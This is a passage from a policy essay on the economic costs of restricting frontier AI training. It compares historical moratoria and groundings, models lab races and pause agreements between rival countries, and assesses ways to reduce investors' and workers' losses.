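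*The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) used employment records to show that employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore drilling rose by 1.2% relative to inland counties, and wages rose by about 2%. Workers in the region did not suffer the collapse that opponents of the moratorium had predicted. However, Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so the results don't show that the moratorium was harmless. BP said it spent over $8 billion on the clean-up in the moratorium's first three months, while drilling companies cut their spending by about $1 billion.

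Taxpayers paid little compensation. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers, and very few of them used it. Two drilling companies later sued the government for $684 million over the stricter safety rules that followed the spill (Law360, *Century Exploration v. US*, 2014). They lost because their leases bound them to future rules issued under the offshore leasing law (Justia, *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States*, 2014). The case was about the new rules rather than the moratorium, but it shows that a government can avoid paying compensation by reserving the right to change the rules.

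### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to defend the plane, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the plane the next day, 13 March, citing new evidence linking the two crashes.

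Airlines had to park 387 Boeing 737 MAX planes. Boeing expected a quick return to service and kept building more until January 2020. It pressed the FAA for an earlier return, but in December 2019 the agency told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The FAA let the model fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. By then Boeing had about 450 undelivered planes.

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it over $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in concessions to airlines. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it agreed to provide $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of those who died. The supplier of the plane's fuselages, Spirit AeroSystems, announced 2,800 layoffs when Boeing stopped production.

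This is good evidence that a regulator can resist intense financial pressure from one of a country's most important companies. But resisting was easier because airlines could fly other models, and the pandemic left them with far more planes than they needed during the last eight months of the grounding. It also helped that foreign regulators had grounded the plane first, so the FAA could not have kept it flying worldwide.

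### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In December 2010 a German law extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Three months later an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan. Within days the German government ordered the oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament closed eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022. The government later let the final three run until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

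The power companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2016 the court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the state had to compensate owners for some of the electricity they could no longer produce, and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes. Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall also demanded more than €4 billion through international arbitration. In 2021 the German government settled all these disputes for €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.43 billion and RWE €880 million.

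The German state had to pay partly because it had encouraged investment and then made that investment worthless a few months later. A government that promises AI companies it will never restrain them risks having to pay too if it changes its mind, although American courts would apply different law.

Closing the reactors also did harm. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A limit on AI could also do harm if development moved to a less careful company or country.

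### Carbon lock-in and fights between asset owners

*Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) argued that economies keep burning fossil fuels partly because technologies and institutions strengthen each other. For example, as more people buy cars, governments build more roads, which make cars more useful, and mechanics, fuel stations and motorists' associations come to depend on driving. Even if car factories lost all their value, these other reasons to keep driving would remain.

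Businesses that rebuild their work around AI could become similarly locked into using it, though not necessarily into faster progress at the frontier. A coal plant can run for 40 years, but companies replace AI chips after about five or six, so the lock-in lasts only if they keep buying chips. Buildings and power lines last much longer than the chips.

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a conflict between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Both groups fight harder as they come to fear losing everything, and policy depends partly on which group is economically stronger.

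AI threatens some assets too, such as the software companies whose shares rose when a slowdown looked more likely in September. If the theory applies, their owners could offset the influence of chipmakers and data-centre owners. But competition from AI threatens these companies far more visibly than a catastrophe does. A catastrophe would threaten almost every asset, including the data centres. But no group of owners has lost money to one so far, so no group has an obvious reason to organise against it.

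### What helped, and how AI differs

All three restrictions followed a highly visible disaster. Germany had argued about nuclear power for decades and passed a phase-out law in 2002, but its government had just extended the reactors' lives when Fukushima led it to close them instead. The drilling restriction stopped only new deepwater wells, and the aviation restriction only one model of aircraft, so the rest of each industry kept working. Customers had a substitute in all three cases, though Germany's was harmful.

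Compensation mattered less when the restrictions were first imposed. Germany settled with its power companies ten years after it decided to close the reactors, and the US government suspended drilling without offering to pay the drilling companies. Compensation might make a measure fairer or easier to defend in court, but both governments acted without the owners' consent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns against relying too much on precedents. Earlier agreements show that countries can accept inspections and similar measures, but not that these measures would work for AI. AI differs from the earlier cases in at least three ways that matter.

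AI might cause a disaster without causing a smaller one first. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to measure when a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, so governments may not learn that they have passed a threshold until afterwards. The July attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning, but it killed nobody and led to pauses that lasted weeks.

Rival states have more to gain from AI than from airliners. China lost little by grounding the 737 MAX first, and the United States lost no military advantage by following. A country that stops training frontier models might fall behind its rival and be unable to catch up.

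Finally, AI chips lose value even while idle. The federal agencies expected the drilling moratorium only to delay oil production, since the oil would still be there when drilling resumed. Depreciation makes each month of a halt more expensive for AI, but it also means that much of the capital at risk would disappear within a few years if companies stopped replacing it.

### Would a cheaper slowdown stop a race?

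In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models laboratories that share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each month of delay reduces the total danger, measured as cumulative hazard. A laboratory accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers (N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is 0.0825. Under a common rule that slows every laboratory equally, nobody gains a head start and the industry counts all the danger, so the threshold is only r, or 0.0025.

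In Gan's scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that is best for the laboratories, this takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. These results depend on assumed numbers and are not forecasts.

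The laboratories in the model race even though they have no debts. Their main reason is the prize, which would remain if a pause became cheaper. Financial pressure affects the common rule more than it affects racing. If the discount rate rises from 3% to 12% a year, the racing threshold rises by about a quarter, to 0.105, but the common rule's threshold quadruples. In this model, impatient investors would barely change how hard a laboratory races, but they could make the industry much less willing to accept a joint slowdown.

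Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a pause between two countries that might cheat. They need enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but will pay for it only if it costs less than they gain from the pause. An agreement can hold while

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η, with ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

C is a country's payoff from a joint pause, R is its payoff from a race, and T is its payoff from cheating when its rival doesn't respond. η is the cost of monitoring, and w is the time a country has to respond before a cheating rival gains a decisive position. In the example, C is 2.5, R is 1, T is 3.2 and η is 27, so w must be at least 6.9 months for the agreement to work.

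At the start of the pause, w is 12 months. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a cheater could catch up faster as the pause goes on. After month 18.9, w falls below 6.9 months and the agreement is no longer workable. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps it workable until month 31.8. If the two countries have equally capable AI, the agreement may never be workable, depending on how long a lead a cheater needs.

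The cost of pausing strongly affects this date. Gan sets it at 0.2 and has already subtracted it from C. If idle data centres doubled it to 0.4, C would fall to 2.3, the formula would require a w of 10.9 months, and the agreement would stop working before month 4. If pausing cost nothing, the agreement could last beyond month 30. The units are arbitrary, but the calculation shows why governments that want a lasting agreement should care about data-centre owners' losses.

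### Which losses could governments and companies reduce?

| Measure | Loss it would reduce | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training but allow inference | Income from existing chips | Barnett |
| Cap new capacity instead of idling old | Money already spent on data centres | States limit construction for other reasons; no known advocate as a way to make a later slowdown cheaper |
| Pause clauses in computing contracts and bonds | Payments due during a halt, and defaults | No known advocate |
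| Disclosure of slowdown risk | Sudden falls in share and bond prices | No known advocate of a specific rule, though Myers West wants more transparent financing |
| Limits on bank lending to AI | Losses of banks and their depositors | The IMF, to protect banks |
| Compensation for a slowdown | Owners', lenders' or workers' losses | No known advocate |

**Limiting training but allowing inference** resembles the drilling moratorium, which stopped new wells but let existing ones produce. Its value depends on whether training chips can serve customers instead. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that its needs could change, leaving it with leased equipment poorly suited to them.

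The measure also works only if governments act early enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, Barnett argues, governments would have to monitor inference too, because developers can't prove they have deleted every copy. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and owners would lose the income the measure was meant to protect.

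**Capping new capacity** shifts the loss from owners of existing data centres to companies that hoped to build or supply new ones. In Gan's model of an agreement, computing power grows during the pause, so a cheater can catch up faster as the pause goes on. A cap could slow this growth. If the growth stopped, a cheater would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first. Gan assumes this growth and doesn't propose a cap.

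A cap would still be expensive. The hyperscalers and Oracle have already signed contracts worth trillions of dollars for future capacity, and the November sell-off suggests investors fear limits on construction. A government could reduce the loss by exempting projects already under construction, but the stock of chips would then keep growing for a year or two.

**Pause clauses** would let a developer postpone payments while a legal limit or an industry-wide agreement stopped its training. Grenada and Barbados have issued bonds that let them postpone payments after a hurricane. Suppose a developer owes a supplier $10 billion and can pay a year late without interest. If the supplier borrows at 10%, the delay costs it $1 billion. If the chance of such a pause is 5% a year, the supplier should charge about $50 million a year for the clause, or 0.5% of the payment.

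The supplier would need the same clause in its own loans, or it would default on them when the developer received relief. The contract would also need a trigger that the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, a developer with too few customers could announce a safety pause to avoid paying rent.

**Disclosure** would spread the loss from a slowdown over time, though it wouldn't make the slowdown less costly overall. Suppose a slowdown would cut a company's value from $100 to $60. If investors think it has a 5% chance of happening, they pay $98 and lose $38 if the slowdown happens. If better disclosure convinces them the chance is 40%, they pay $84 and lose $24. The lower price would also discourage some investment before the slowdown. Anthropic already warns investors about pauses, but a rule could require every large developer, cloud company and chipmaker to estimate what a six-month or two-year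 limit on training would cost it.

**Limits on bank lending** would leave more of the loss from a slowdown with shareholders, who chose to take the risk. The limits would help less if private credit funds made the loans instead, since pension savers and insurers would then bear more of the loss.

### Waiting makes the bill larger

Suppose companies own $1 trillion of new chips and write them off evenly over five years. The table shows the chips' book value in three cases.

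| | Today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total grows by 50% a year | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Companies buy only enough to keep the total constant | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Companies buy no more chips | $1 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

If a government restricts training in three years, owners will have $3.4 trillion of chips at stake, or $0.4 trillion if it also stops new purchases today. Even holding the total constant would cut the $3.4 trillion by 70%.

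The table leaves out the cost of stopping purchases, which would fall on chipmakers immediately. It also uses accounting values, but old chips could sell for much more than their book value if new ones became scarce. Their owners would then have more to lose from a later limit on training. Data centres and power plants would keep most of their value for longer than the chips.

Delay also makes a training limit harder to enforce. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. At the high rate, it would need fewer than 30, and an inspector would struggle to find them. A limit may therefore be cheapest if it is set before most people think it necessary, which is difficult for governments that have usually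 acted after a disaster.

### Would compensation reward reckless building?

A promise to repay investors after a slowdown would create moral hazard, just as an expected rescue does. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro similarly argued in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that owners who expect full compensation may build too much on land that the state might later need.

Suppose a data centre would make its owner $3 billion if AI development continued and lose them $6 billion if the government slowed it down. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the expected result is a loss of $0.6 billion (0.6 × $3 billion − 0.4 × $6 billion), and a careful investor wouldn't build it. If the government promised to cover the whole loss, the investor would expect a profit of $1.8 billion. Covering only half the loss would still leave an expected profit of $0.6 billion.

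The government could reduce this problem by covering only data centres that companies had started before it announced the scheme. The payments then couldn't encourage companies to start new ones after that, but companies that expected such a scheme might build faster to qualify. The government could also state in every lease of federal land for a data centre that future safety rules apply without compensation, as it did in the offshore oil leases. No one in AI policy is known to advocate this.

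Paying workers creates much less of this problem, because electricians and engineers don't decide how many data centres to build. Small suppliers may also need help, since the federal agencies expected them to lose more jobs during the drilling moratorium than large companies, which could afford to keep their staff. These payments would do little to win over the chipmakers and investors with the most to lose, but they would weaken the claim that a slowdown must ruin ordinary people who depend on the industry.
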